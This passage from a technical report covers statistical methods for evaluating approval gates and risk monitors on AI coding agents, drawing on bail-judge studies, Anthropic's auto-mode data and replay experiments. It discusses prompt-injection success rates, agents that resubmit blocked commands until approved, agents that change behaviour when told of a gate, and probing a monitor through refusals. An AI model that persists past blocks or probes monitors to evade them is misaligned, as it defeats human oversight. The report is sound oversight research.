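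Contraction cannot evaluate a gate that approves more than the most lenient reviewer does. It also discards the other reviewers' outcomes. With only 18 remaining harms, the 95% interval runs from about 1.0 to 2.6 per 100 proposals, which includes B's 2.4. The method depends on reviewers disagreeing, so it provides no outcomes for the kinds of cases they all reject. De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed using the experts' agreement to label those cases.

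In 2018, Kleinberg and co-authors used differences between judges, along with other methods, to compare an algorithm with bail decisions in New York City. They estimated that following the algorithm's risk ranking could reduce misconduct by up to about a quarter without detaining more people, or reduce detention by about two fifths without increasing misconduct. Contraction alone could not produce these estimates, because the algorithm would release some people whom judges had detained, and the researchers had to predict how those people would have behaved if released.

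An algorithm that predicts one outcome better than judges do may not account for others. Judges may care especially about violent crime or racial inequity, for example. Similarly, if an evaluation counted only lost data, a review system trained to prevent data loss could look better than human reviewers who were also trying to prevent leaks.

### Extrapolating to a reviewer who approves everything

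A reviewer who approved every proposal would leave no outcomes missing. Arnold and colleagues imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone, and use the outcomes of defendants released by real judges to estimate how often that judge's defendants would miss court or be arrested again. They needed this rate to measure discrimination, because judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants, but the gap could partly reflect differences in these risks.

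Their data covered 595,186 cases and 268 judges. For each judge and each racial group, they calculated the release rate and the misconduct rate among released defendants. More lenient judges tended to have higher misconduct rates, as expected if they also released riskier people. The researchers fitted a line through these points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. At that point every defendant is released, so misconduct per released defendant equals misconduct per defendant, and the rate that was misleading for comparing A with C is the right one to use.

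Extrapolating with a straight line gave an estimated misconduct risk of 33.8% for all white defendants and 40.0% for all Black defendants. A more flexible curve gave 34.6% and 43.6%. The two estimates for Black defendants differ by 3.6 percentage points, six times the standard error of the straight-line estimate, so this standard error greatly understates the uncertainty. Without extrapolation, the data were consistent with a risk between 20.4% and 43.7% for white defendants and between 23.1% and 53.6% for Black defendants.

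The main conclusion did not depend on the choice of curve. Even the most conservative of the three versions attributed 62% of the 6.8-point gap in release rates to judges treating defendants with the same misconduct potential differently. With white defendants' risk at 34.6%, Black defendants' risk would have had to be 51.6%, near the top of its possible range, for risk to explain the whole gap.

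Arnold and colleagues also tested the extrapolation on a quantity they knew for everyone. They predicted each defendant's misconduct from recorded characteristics, extrapolated from the average prediction among released defendants, and compared the result with the actual average for all defendants. The two were close, although the 95% interval from the flexible curve narrowly excluded the actual average for white defendants. An analyst of review logs could run the same test with a risk score logged for both blocked and approved proposals. A close match would give the extrapolation some support, but it would not show that the harm the score fails to predict follows the same curve.

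The method requires the average harm rate among approved actions to change with the approval rate as the fitted curve assumes, but it does not require nested decisions. Two systems alone provide little basis for choosing a curve. Suppose B approves 80 of every 100 proposals and 3% of its approved actions cause harm, while A approves 90 and 5% cause harm. A straight line through these rates reaches 7% at 100 approvals, or 7 harms per 100 proposals. A straight line through harms per 100 proposals, which are 2.4 for B and 4.5 for A, reaches 6.6. Compared with no review, A averts an estimated 2.5 harms per 100 proposals using the first line and 2.1 using the second.

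Claude Code's mode that skips permission checks resembles the supremely lenient judge. But users choose when to turn it on, and if they do so mostly in disposable environments, those sessions will show less harm than would occur if everyone else's agents ran without review.

### From several reviewers to a range or a single number

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use random assignment to bound the total harm from executing every action, without fitting a curve. They calculate a worst-case range from each decision-maker's cases, counting all the blocked cases as harmless for the lower limit and as harmful for the upper limit. Because every decision-maker receives comparable cases, the true total must lie within all of these ranges. The combined range therefore runs from the highest lower limit to the lowest upper limit.

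For A, the range is 4.5 to 14.5 harms per 100 proposals. For B, it is 2.4 to 22.4, so adding B does not narrow A's range. A strict reviewer never narrows the range when a more lenient one approves everything it approves. But suppose a system D approves 80 of 100 proposals and lets through six harms. Its range is 6 to 26, and combining it with A narrows the range to between 6 and 14.5. D narrows the range because it must have approved something harmful that A would have blocked.

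Chen and colleagues calculate these limits separately for each group of cases with the same recorded information. This can help when reviewers are lenient about different things. For example, if one reviewer approves nearly all shell commands and another approves nearly all network requests, each provides a narrow range for one kind of proposal.

Getting a single number requires an additional assumption, which limits how the reviewers' private information can affect both approval and harm. The estimated harm rate among all cases with the same X is then

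Cov(A·Y, Z | X) / Cov(A, Z | X),

where Z is the assigned reviewer, A is the approval indicator, and Cov is covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. With two reviewers, this is the difference in harm per proposal divided by the difference in approval rate. For systems A and B, it is 2.1/10, or 21%.

This is the same calculation as before, interpreted differently. If B's approvals are nested within A's, 21% is the harm rate among the proposals on which A and B disagree. The additional assumption extends that rate to all proposals. This must be wrong in the example, because the upper bound calculated from A's log is 14.5 harms per 100 proposals if everything were executed. Disputed proposals are more dangerous than typical ones, as we would expect if reviewers have any skill.

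The assumption can hold if X contains everything that predicts harm. It also holds if all reviewers use their private information in the same way and a lenient reviewer's extra approvals are a representative sample of the proposals with that value of X. Chen and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many real applications.

They tested classifiers based on both approaches on 10,459 approved home loans with known repayment outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers, assigned one at random to each application, and hid the outcomes of the simulated rejections. Weighting by the approval probability estimated from recorded features did about as well as making no correction. The classifier trained on the ranges did better than the one trained on single estimates, even in simulations where the additional assumption was true. This is probably because calculating the single estimate involves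 dividing by an estimated covariance, which makes the result unstable when the covariance is small.

### Randomised advice to judges

An experiment can also keep the same reviewers and randomise the help they receive. Ben-Michael, Imai and co-authors developed a framework for this in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). The experimenter randomly selects which cases come with an AI recommendation, and a human makes every decision. The design is single-blinded so that the recommendation can affect the outcome only through the human's decision. In a test of agent review, for example, the agent should not know whether the reviewer saw a risk score.

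Suppose A now stands for human reviewers working alone and B for the same reviewers with a risk score beside each prompt. The log shows harmful approvals directly, 4.5 and 2.4 per 100 proposals. It cannot show how many harmless proposals the reviewers blocked in either group, but it does show the difference:

1. The reviewers approve 85.5 harmless proposals without the score and 77.6 with it.
2. Random assignment gives both groups the same expected number of harmless proposals, though nobody knows that number.
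3. The harmless proposals that the reviewers did not approve are the ones they blocked, so the score causes 7.9 more harmless blocks per 100 proposals.

The unknown total cancels when the analyst subtracts one group from the other. The score therefore prevents 2.1 harms but adds 7.9 unnecessary blocks, so it is worth using if one harm is worse than about 3.8 such blocks. This calculation does not require nested approvals.

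The framework also compares human decisions with those the AI would make alone. This comparison is harder because the AI would approve some cases that the humans blocked, and the logs contain no outcomes for those cases. Without further assumptions, the data may only narrow the difference to a range.

Researchers used this approach in the first randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk-scoring tool that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, reports that analyses of the trial found a null result. Judges who received the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but they might have made many of the same decisions without them, so the 70% figure doesn't measure how many decisions the recommendations changed.

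*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) is an earlier analysis of preliminary data from the trial. It found suggestive evidence that the tool might help judges avoid unnecessarily harsh decisions about women, while encouraging stricter decisions about men it rated as risky. If these effects are real, they can offset each other in an average. A risk score could likewise make reviewers more lenient towards routine commands and stricter towards unusual ones, with little change in the overall approval rate.

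*Man and machine* describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people who received algorithmic recommendations predicted more accurately than a control group but much less accurately than the algorithm. People lose some of an algorithm's advantage when they override good recommendations.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used differences between bail judges to measure the value of overriding an algorithm's recommendations. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. In a sample of 62 judges discussed in *Man and machine*, those who outperformed the algorithm were less likely to release defendants with aggravating conditions or violent charges against an adult. Underperforming judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses,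 although such an address did not predict misconduct particularly well.

Both groups of judges used information beyond the algorithm's recommendation, but only one group used it well. An organisation that lets users override its gate could also have both kinds of user, and it could not tell from an average over all users whose overrides to trust.

### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real Claude Code sessions. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode contained a harmful action at production-level severity that the user had not explicitly requested.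 Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

This comparison measures harm that happened, which is what review should reduce, rather than the number of blocks. But it is not randomized, and its denominator is flagged sessions rather than all sessions.

Measuring harm per session instead of per flagged session could reverse the result. Suppose the pipeline flags 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Of 10,000 manual sessions, it flags 100, of which 6.3 contain serious harm. Of 10,000 auto mode sessions, it flags 300, of which 7.2 do. Auto mode would then have more flagged harm per session, despite its lower rate among flagged sessions. This happens whenever the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often. Anthropic's post does not give the flag rates. They could plausibly differ, for instance if a blocked attempt at a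 dangerous action is enough to trigger a flag. Auto mode would then have many flagged sessions in which the gate had prevented the harm. These would lower its rate of harm among flagged sessions, just as harmless approvals lower the harm per approved action. Harmful sessions that the pipeline never flagged are missing from both figures.

Users also chose their mode. Auto mode was not yet the default in May and June, so its users had turned it on or worked for a company that had. The work they did in auto mode may have been less risky than average, because Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Users who follow this advice put the work most likely to cause production-level harm into the manual group.

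This difference alone could produce figures like Anthropic's. Suppose serious harm occurs in 20% of flagged sessions that involve production systems and 1% of the others, whichever mode the user chose. If about 28% of the manual sessions and 7% of the auto mode sessions involved production systems, the harm rate would be about 6.3% for manual sessions and 2.3% for auto mode sessions. Comparing sessions with similar tasks and similar access would test this explanation.

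Other differences between users would make auto mode look worse than it is. According to Anthropic, auto mode lets agents work longer without interruption, and longer sessions have more opportunities for harm. Comparing harm per completed task would show whether auto mode causes less harm for the same amount of work.

Under "manual approval", many users have standing permissions that let shell commands run without anyone reading them. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these permissions, such as permission to run any Python code. Part of its advantage could therefore come from reviewing commands that nobody reviewed in the manual group. That would benefit users, but it would not show that the gate judges commands better than a person who reads the prompt.

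The model that graded the sessions could favour auto mode if it resembles auto mode's gate. The gate checks whether an action matches what the user wanted, and the grader assessed how explicitly the user had asked for it. If both misread the same vague requests as permission, the gate will let the resulting actions through and the grader will not count them as unrequested. Human reviewers make different mistakes, which the grader is more likely to catch. Anthropic does not name the grading model or report how closely its grades matched people's. It could test for this bias by taking a random sample of sessions from each mode, removing the prompts and denials that would reveal the mode, and having people grade them without being told which mode was used.

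Anthropic also does not report how many sessions it graded or a margin of error. Chance could easily produce a difference of 3.9 percentage points with 100 flagged sessions in each mode, but it would be a very unlikely explanation with 1,000 in each. Anthropic probably had enough sessions, given how widely developers use Claude Code, but readers cannot check.

Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It published the comparison in a post announcing that auto mode would become the default, where it also reported that business users who adopt auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. Anthropic chose the measures and reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review on all of them. The figures may still be right, and their direction agrees with Anthropic's experiment on planted commands, in which users could not choose between modes. But outsiders cannot repeat the analysis with a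 different definition of harm or a different set of sessions.

The change of default could provide better evidence. From August 14, new sessions on three types of plan started in auto mode unless the user had set another default, while Enterprise accounts still had to opt in. Anthropic could compare how harm per session changed on each type of plan, counting every session whatever mode the user chose. This would reduce the bias from users' choices, but Anthropic would have to assume that harm rates on the different plans would have followed similar trends without the change. It would not have needed that assumption if it had switched accounts over in random order.

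### A test of two companies' gates

Anthropic also commissioned a comparison that included OpenAI's Codex. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, tested 72 scenarios in which material the agent reads contains hidden instructions to do something harmful, such as leaking data, and ran each scenario ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 42 (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

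Every system faced the same scenarios, so users' choices could not distort the comparison. But the difference between 0% and 5.83% is between whole products, and most of it does not come from the gates. Without a gate, the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex's gate was therefore associated with 95 fewer successful attacks out of 720, a reduction of about 69%. Against Anthropic's latest models, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without a gate, so Anthropic's gate had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The test is evidence that the Claude models resisted these attacks better, but it provides almost no evidence about which company's gate is better.

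The evaluators optimised the attacks against an older Claude model that was not in the comparison, and used their own browser connection instead of either company's. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the results. The effective sample is also smaller than 720, because the runs repeat 72 scenarios ten times each. If no attack succeeds in 72 independently chosen scenarios, attacks could still succeed in up to about 4% of other scenarios of the same kind.

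## Agents that act again after a block

A block can affect more than the action it stops. A stopping gate also removes everything the agent would have done later in the episode (one run of an agent on a task). After a retry gate refuses an action, the agent may try another command, change course or give up. The estimates so far mostly leave out these effects and treat the agent's proposals as a fixed list, from which a block removes one action and changes nothing else.

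A persistent agent can make a useless reviewer look effective. In the worked example, each of the 2,000 risky proposals has a 40% chance of approval and a 20% chance of harm if it runs. If the agent resubmits every blocked command until the reviewer approves it, the reviewer blocks each command 1.5 times on average, so the log contains 3,000 blocks. A single-decision analysis counts each block as averting 0.2 harms, or 600 in total. But all 2,000 commands eventually run and cause 400 harms, as many as without a reviewer. Unconfoundedness and overlap hold for every proposal in this log, but the analysis fails because it assumes that no harm follows a block.

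When a block makes an agent give up, estimates from the log instead understate the harm that oversight prevents. For example, if blocking the third step ends a plan that would have deleted a database at the ninth step, the block also prevented the deletion, but the log doesn't show this because the agent never proposed deleting the database.

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how quickly a log stops applying after a mid-episode change, though the change was a switch to another language model, not a block. Gonuguntla ran coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, then went back to a point 30% or 70% of the way through each episode and continued from there with a different model. After early switches, 74–77% of runs departed from the log at the next command, and only 3–8% of the remaining logged steps still applied. A block may disturb an agent less than a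 new model does. But even when the same model continued from the early point, 6% of runs with one model and 35% with the other departed from the log immediately, because the software running the models did not always reproduce its earlier output.

### The assumptions at every step

Write Hₜ for the history at step t, which is the current proposal and everything logged before the decision on it, including earlier proposals, decisions and results. Hₜ takes the place of X, and e(Hₜ) is the chance that the reviewer approves at that step. To evaluate a new rule, the analyst then has to assume:

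- Consistency: the agent and its environment respond to a given sequence of approvals and blocks in the same way under either rule.
- Sequential unconfoundedness: among episodes with the same logged history, the decision at step t is unrelated to the harm that would follow under the new rule.
- Sequential overlap: in every history that the new rule can lead to, the old rule had some chance of making any decision that the new rule might make there.

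When agents can act again after a block, overlap has to hold for blocks as well as approvals. A log in which every action ran is a poor basis for evaluating a retry gate, because no agent in it was ever blocked.

Unconfoundedness is also harder to defend over a whole episode. A developer who knows that the agent is working on a disposable system may approve all 20 of its commands for that reason, so one unlogged fact affects 20 decisions.

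### How the weights multiply

The probability of a whole episode is a product over its steps. Each step contributes the chance that the agent makes that proposal, the chance that the reviewer makes that decision, and the chance that the environment returns that result, all given the history. A new review rule changes only the reviewer's part. When the analyst divides the episode's probability under the new rule by its probability under the old one, everything else cancels, and the weight of the episode is

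w = r₁ · r₂ · … · r_T,

where T is the number of steps and rₜ is the ratio used for single decisions, with Hₜ in place of X.

The analyst therefore doesn't need to know how likely the agent was to write a particular command. If the agent is replaced, the analyst does need these probabilities, because they no longer cancel. They are often unknown, and *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes learning a simulator of logged episodes instead. Gonuguntla adds that a new model may write commands the old one would almost never have written, so the weights could be useless even if the probabilities were known.

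Estimating what would happen if every action were executed means setting π to 1 at every step, so only episodes in which the reviewer approved every action count. If each of 20 steps has a 0.9 chance of approval, such an episode has a weight of 1/0.9²⁰, or about 8. If the chance is 0.7, the weight is about 1,250. Out of 10,000 episodes, the reviewer would approve every action in about 1,200 at 0.9, but in only about 8 at 0.7.

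Smaller changes are easier to evaluate, as with single decisions, but longer episodes still make evaluation harder. Suppose a new rule raises the approval probability from 0.9 to 0.95 at every step. A 20-step episode has a weight of 2.9 if it has no blocks and 0.66 if it has two. Because the weights vary, 10,000 of these episodes are equivalent to about 5,800 equally weighted ones. With 100-step episodes, 10,000 are equivalent to about 650.

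Errors in the approval probabilities also multiply across steps. If the true probability is 0.88 and the analyst uses 0.90, each step's ratio is about 2% too low, but the weight of a fully approved 20-step episode is about 8 when it should be about 13.

Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a standard way to reduce these weights. A later decision can't change harm that has already happened, so each harm needs only the ratios up to its own step. With an approval probability of 0.7, a harm at step 3 then has a weight of about 3 instead of 1,250. The log must record the step at which each harm occurred. The analyst can also normalise the weights at each step, as the Hájek estimator does for single decisions. Harm late in a long episode still gets a very large weight, and Jiang and Li warn that the variance can easily grow exponentially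 with the number of steps.

### Sequential doubly robust estimation

Jiang and Li extend the doubly robust estimator to sequences by treating each step as a single decision whose outcome is the harm at that step plus the estimated harm afterwards. It needs an outcome model q(Hₜ, a), which predicts the harm from step t to the end of the episode if the decision is a and the new rule handles the rest. Write v(Hₜ) for the average of these predictions over the decisions the new rule might make, and Yₜ for the harm at step t. Starting at the last step and working backwards, the analyst calculates

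Vₜ = v(Hₜ) + rₜ · [Yₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − q(Hₜ, Aₜ)],

with V set to zero after the last step. The average of V₁ over all episodes is the estimated harm per episode under the new rule.

For example, an analyst might want to know how much harm two-step episodes would do if every step were executed. The reviewer approves each step with probability 0.4, and the model predicts 0.2 harms per executed step. In one episode, the reviewer approved both steps, and only the second did harm.

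1. At the second step, the estimate is 0.2 + 2.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 2.2.
2. At the first step, it is 0.4 + 2.5 × (0 + 2.2 − 0.4) = 4.9.

Weighting alone would count this episode as 2.5² = 6.25 harms. An episode whose first step the reviewer blocked counts as 0.4, the model's prediction, whereas weighting alone would count it as zero. No episode contains 4.9 harms, but the average of these counts over many episodes is right.

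As with single decisions, the estimate is unbiased if the approval probabilities are known and the outcome model is fitted on separate data. A good model reduces only the part of the variance that comes from the reviewer's random decisions. The agent and its environment are also unpredictable, and the weights magnify the resulting variance however good the model is. Jiang and Li prove that if the analyst treats every history as distinct and assumes nothing more, no unbiased estimator has lower variance than theirs with a perfect outcome model. For 20 steps with an approval probability of 0.7 at each step, this means that 10,000 episodes provide about as much information on what the last command does as eight episodes in which every command ran.

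In Jiang and Li's experiments, the new estimator was more accurate than weighting on Mountain Car, a simulated control task with 100 steps. But two numbers described the whole state of that task, and the logged decisions were random choices among three actions. A coding agent's history is a long text that hardly ever recurs, and the outcome model would have to predict what the agent does after a refusal, perhaps from a handful of examples. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) avoids the long product by using one ratio that compares how common a state is under each rule. That helps most when the same states recur, so this method is also poorly suited to free-text histories.

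### Why a monitor's accuracy is not enough

A developer who has never run a gate has no refusals to learn from, but can measure what the agent does when nothing blocks it and how accurate the monitor is. The monitor is the model that scores each proposal's risk for the gate. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that these two measurements do not determine how well a blocking system would perform.

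The proof compares two agents that each make two proposals. We can call them the compliant agent and the persistent agent.

1. Each agent's first proposal is harmful with probability q. The monitor gives every proposal the same score, so it is equally uninformative about both agents.
2. If the first proposal runs, the second is always harmless. Logs of the two agents without a gate are therefore indistinguishable.
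3. If a gate blocks the first proposal, the compliant agent's second proposal is harmless, but the persistent agent's is harmful with probability p.
4. A developer who will accept no harm at all has to block the first proposal in both cases. This blocks 1 − q harmless proposals per episode on average, and the compliant agent needs no further blocks.
5. The gate must also block the persistent agent's second proposal, so the total rises to (1 − q) + (1 − p).

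If q is 0.2 and p is 0.5, the developer has to block 0.8 harmless proposals per episode for the compliant agent and 1.3 for the persistent one. With the same values, a gate that blocked only the first proposal would eliminate harm from the compliant agent but would increase the persistent agent's harms from 0.2 to 0.5 per episode.

Without a gate, both agents produce the same data, so even a million more ungated episodes would not distinguish them. A better monitor would block fewer harmless proposals and so reduce the difference between the agents' losses, and a perfect one would block none. With a fallible monitor, the developer has to observe how the agent responds to blocks.

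Ray also ran a tool-using agent with and without gates on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which material the agent reads can contain malicious instructions. A strict gate that blocked 78% of calls reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 episodes, but also lowered task success from 25% to 18%. A lighter gate that blocked 12% of calls reduced successful attacks to 30, a difference that was not statistically significant.

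A separate comparison ran the same 389 tasks with and without each gate. With the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was absent and 5 only when it was present. With the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. An analyst could not have found those 22 by checking which attacks in the ungated log the lighter gate would have blocked. Ray takes these 22 as proof that blocking changed what the agent did later. Some of them could be ordinary variation if the agent's behaviour differs from run to run, as it did in Gonuguntla's same-model runs. Repeating the ungated runs would show how many new attacks appear by chance.

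### Replaying a log up to the first difference

Some logged episodes would have gone the same way under a new gate, so their outcomes are already known. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, separate these from the episodes that need more evidence. Their logs come from systems in which a monitor scores every proposal but everything runs. They apply the new gate to the logged scores, one step at a time, until its decision first differs from the old one. Everything before that step would have happened under the new gate too. Each episode then belongs to one of three groups:

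- In an agreeing episode, the two rules never differ, and the logged harm counts as it stands.
- In a stopped episode, the new gate ends the run at the first difference. The analyst counts the harm up to that step and declares a value for what happens afterwards.
- In a continuing episode, the new gate refuses the proposal and the agent carries on. The log doesn't contain what follows.

The expected harm under the new gate is the sum over the three groups. The method needs no approval probabilities, so no weights can become extremely large. A stricter stopping gate never produces continuing episodes, but a retry gate produces more of them as episodes get longer. In one log with up to 40 steps per episode, Zhao and colleagues found that 77% of episodes agreed with a retry gate when they considered only the first step. When they considered all 40 steps, 57% agreed, and the log alone could only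 narrow the probability of harm to between 0.043 and 0.473.

Replay depends on two assumptions that cannot be confirmed from the log. The first is that only the gate changes, while the model, tools and users stay the same. A provider that updates a model without changing its name would violate this. The second is that the agent does not anticipate the change, since an agent that knows about the gate may behave differently before the gate blocks anything.

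The declared value of a stop is a third assumption. Zhao and colleagues count a stop as a failed task, keep any harm before it and add none afterwards. For one stopping gate, replaying 1,000 logged episodes predicted a harm probability of 0.039, and 1,000 live runs produced 0.030. The difference was within the 0.03 margin they had set in advance. But the gate stopped 372 of the logged episodes before any harm had occurred. If users then ran the blocked commands by hand and a share p of those episodes ended in harm, the total would be 0.039 + 0.372p, which exceeds 0.10 when p is above about 16%. The live runs could not test this because they also ended at the stop.

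### Recording when harm occurred

To subtract the harm that a stop prevents, the analyst has to know whether the harm came before or after the stop. Suppose an episode has four steps with risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and a new gate would stop it at any score above 0.94. The gate would have prevented harm at the fourth step but not at the second. If the log records only that the episode contained harm, the analyst can't tell which case occurred, and more episodes of the same kind would not help.

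Zhao and colleagues prove more generally that a log is sufficient for replaying agreeing and stopped episodes, whatever the old system's behaviour, only if any two episodes that look the same in it contribute the same amount to the estimate. The log doesn't have to keep everything. On 300 episodes, a reduced log with the scores, the harm and cost at each step, and the final outcome gave the same 95% upper confidence limit on the stopping gate's harm probability as the full record, 0.064. Without the timing of harm, the limit rose to 0.159, because the analyst had to allow for the possibility that all the harm in stopped episodes happened before the stop.

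An analyst can sometimes work out the timing later. In all 1,200 episodes in a simulated airline booking system, a program correctly identified from the logged commands which step had broken the rules. This would be harder if a person had to judge the harm or if the damage came to light a week later.

### A test on 7,200 episodes

The main test of AGENT-RISK used 7,200 episodes in which an agent worked on sandboxed tasks through a bash command line. Harm meant breaking one of four fixed rules, such as a ban on network access, and a program checked for violations. Zhao and colleagues evaluated two retry gates, each allowing two retries. The lenient gate would have blocked at least one action in 14% of the episodes, and the strict gate in 41%.

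While recording the log, the software saved a copy of the sandbox before every step with a risk score above a low threshold, without reference to either gate. For every episode in which a gate would have blocked a step, the researchers later restored the copy from just before the first block, refused the proposal and let the agent continue. They finalized their predictions before looking at the results of live runs with each gate.

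For the strict gate, the calculation was:

1. The gate agreed with the log in 4,271 episodes, of which 387 contained harm.
2. In 92 episodes, the first block came at the last step, so the agent had no chance to do anything else. Harm had already occurred in 23 of them.
3. In the other 2,837 episodes, the agent would have continued. If all of these ended in harm, the total would be 3,247 out of 7,200, or 0.451. If the agent did nothing harmful after a refusal, only harm before the block would count, and the total would be 0.100.
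4. In the reruns, 730 of the 2,837 contained harm, before or after the block. The total was therefore 1,140 out of 7,200, or 0.158.

The table compares the different ways of estimating the probability of harm per episode.

| Method | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| Log alone, any behaviour after a refusal | 0.244 to 0.345 | 0.100 to 0.451 |
| Ignoring the gate | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Counting each retry as a stop | 0.2445 | 0.100 |
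| Removing blocked calls and keeping the rest of the log | 0.311 | 0.190 |
| Reruns from saved states | 0.279 | 0.158 |
| Live runs | 0.288 | 0.165 |

Zhao and colleagues had decided in advance to approve a gate only if they could be 95% confident that its harm probability was at most 0.25 and its task success rate at least 0.37. The log alone was not enough to decide on either gate, because both harm ranges include 0.25. The reruns and the live runs both led to approving the strict gate and rejecting the lenient one.

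Counting retries as stops would have reversed both decisions if someone had relied on the point estimates alone. This method underestimated the lenient gate's harm because it left out what agents did after a refusal. Its estimate was 0.2445, just under the limit. It also underestimated the strict gate's task success, because some agents finished the task after a refusal. That estimate was 0.334, too low for approval. Allowing for sampling error would have prevented the wrong approval of the lenient gate, but only because the harm estimate was so close to the limit.

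Removing blocked calls while keeping the rest of the log applies the fixed-list assumption to whole episodes. This led to the right decisions here but overestimated harm by 0.023 and 0.025. These errors are modest, but they could have changed the decision about a gate closer to the limit.

The reruns came close to the live results but slightly understated harm. Live harm was higher in all four of the researchers' comparisons for retry gates, by between 0.001 and 0.008. The differences for the two gates in the table were within the preset margin of 0.015, but their 90% intervals excluded zero. One possible reason is that the saved copies left something out, since the researchers checked only that the files matched. This hardly matters for the strict gate, because the reruns would have to understate the harm rate in continuing episodes by about 23 percentage points for the true total to exceed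 0.25. For a gate with an estimate of 0.245, a very small understatement would be enough.

The starting state made a large difference in another test, in which a second agent took over the first agent's workspace. The second agent did harm in 11.5% of these episodes, and in about 12% when it started from a saved copy of a workspace the first agent had left. When it started from a clean workspace, it did harm in 17.8% of episodes.

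The reruns for both gates took 31,706 calls to the agent, 15% as many as the full live runs. A live test just large enough to reach both decisions reliably would have taken about twice as many calls as the reruns. But the reruns save calls only if the log already exists. If an organisation had to create the log first, a live test would have needed about half as many calls as the log and reruns together. A live test would also have let agents operate under a gate that might turn out to be unsafe, which matters less in a sandbox than in a company's live systems.

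None of the agents in these tests were trying to evade oversight. They came from a single family of open-weight models, with 14 and 27 billion parameters, and worked in two environments, the sandbox and the simulated airline. An agent trying to get a harmful command past the gate might use a refusal to work out what the monitor looks for. The 0.007 difference between reruns and live runs for the strict gate is little evidence of how accurate reruns would be for such an agent.

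### Telling the agent about the gate

Zhao and colleagues also tested the effect of telling the agent about the gate from the start. They ran 400 tasks with a stopping gate that the prompt didn't mention, then compared them with the same 400 tasks run with a prompt that announced it. The gate stopped 153 episodes without the announcement and 181 with it, a difference of 7 percentage points (95% interval about 2 to 12). Replaying logs from agents that didn't know about the gate therefore underestimated how often it would stop agents that had been told about it.

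With the announcement, more of the agent's episodes reached the score at which the gate stops them, so by the monitor's standards the agent did not become more cautious. Harm occurred in 10 of the 400 episodes both with and without the announcement, but with so few cases the test could have missed a sizeable change. The experiment also doesn't show that the agent understood there was a gate and reacted to it, because any extra text in a prompt can change what a model does. A third version with an equally long but irrelevant notice would have helped to separate the two explanations.

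Under either explanation, if a developer plans to mention the gate in the agent's instructions, the log used to evaluate the gate should come from agents with those instructions. An agent that keeps notes between episodes could also learn about an unannounced gate from having actions refused in earlier episodes. Replay might then predict the gate's effect well for the first week but become less accurate as the notes accumulate.

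## Producing the missing evidence: randomised review, audits, planted actions and counterfactual runs

An organisation that runs agents can collect some of the outcomes its review log lacks. It can randomly choose which actions go to review, execute a sample of blocked actions in a sandbox, show reviewers commands it knows to be dangerous, or restore a saved state and try the other decision. Each design replaces an assumption about blocked actions with an observation. Some can cause the harm they are meant to measure, and others produce results that must still be converted into an estimate of harm averted.

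### Randomised review

In the simplest experiment, the software randomly chooses whether to send each proposal to the reviewer or execute it directly. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, so the experiment doesn't require unconfoundedness or overlap in the reviewer's decisions.

In the worked example, 5,000 directly executed proposals would cause 240 harms and 5,000 reviewed ones would cause 118, so review would avert 122 harms among 5,000 proposals, or 244 among all 10,000. In the variant where reviewers privately know which commands target a live system, the directly executed half would cause 340 harms and the reviewed half would still cause 118, so the experiment would correctly estimate that review averts 444 harms. The estimate from the ordinary log is 244 in both cases. If someone also follows up the blocked proposals, the reviewed group's total includes any harm the blocks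 led to, and nobody has to assume Y(0) is zero.

The experiment causes the 122 harms that review would have prevented, and its estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 171 to 317. Skipping review for only 5% of proposals would reduce the extra harms to about 12 but widen the interval to 54 to 434.

In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues avoided this problem by using simulated environments. One was τ-bench Retail, in which an agent handles orders for customers of an online shop. Each time the agent proposed a tool call, the software either sent it for review or executed it directly, each with probability 1/2. The paper uses A = 1 for review, whereas this report uses it for approval. The reviewer, a language model called GPT-6 Luna, could approve the call, replace it with a different one or ask the customer for more information. The study therefore estimates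 how review affects whether the agent completes the task, including any benefit from the reviewer's suggestions. A reviewer that could only block calls might help less, or reduce success.

Sawarni and colleagues estimate three effects:

- the effect of reviewing one call when each later call still has an even chance of review;
- the effect of reviewing one call when every later call runs without review;
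- the effect of following a policy for a whole episode, such as reviewing every order cancellation, compared with never reviewing.

They estimate the first effect using the doubly robust formula with the known probability of 1/2, so a poor outcome model doesn't bias the estimate.

The other two effects are harder to estimate because few long episodes happen to follow the policy in question. The researchers therefore use a structural nested mean model, which describes how the effect of a review varies with the circumstances. To estimate the effect of reviewing one call with no later reviews, the procedure is:

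1. Assume that the effect of a review is a weighted sum of recorded features, such as which tool the agent wants to use and whether an earlier call failed.
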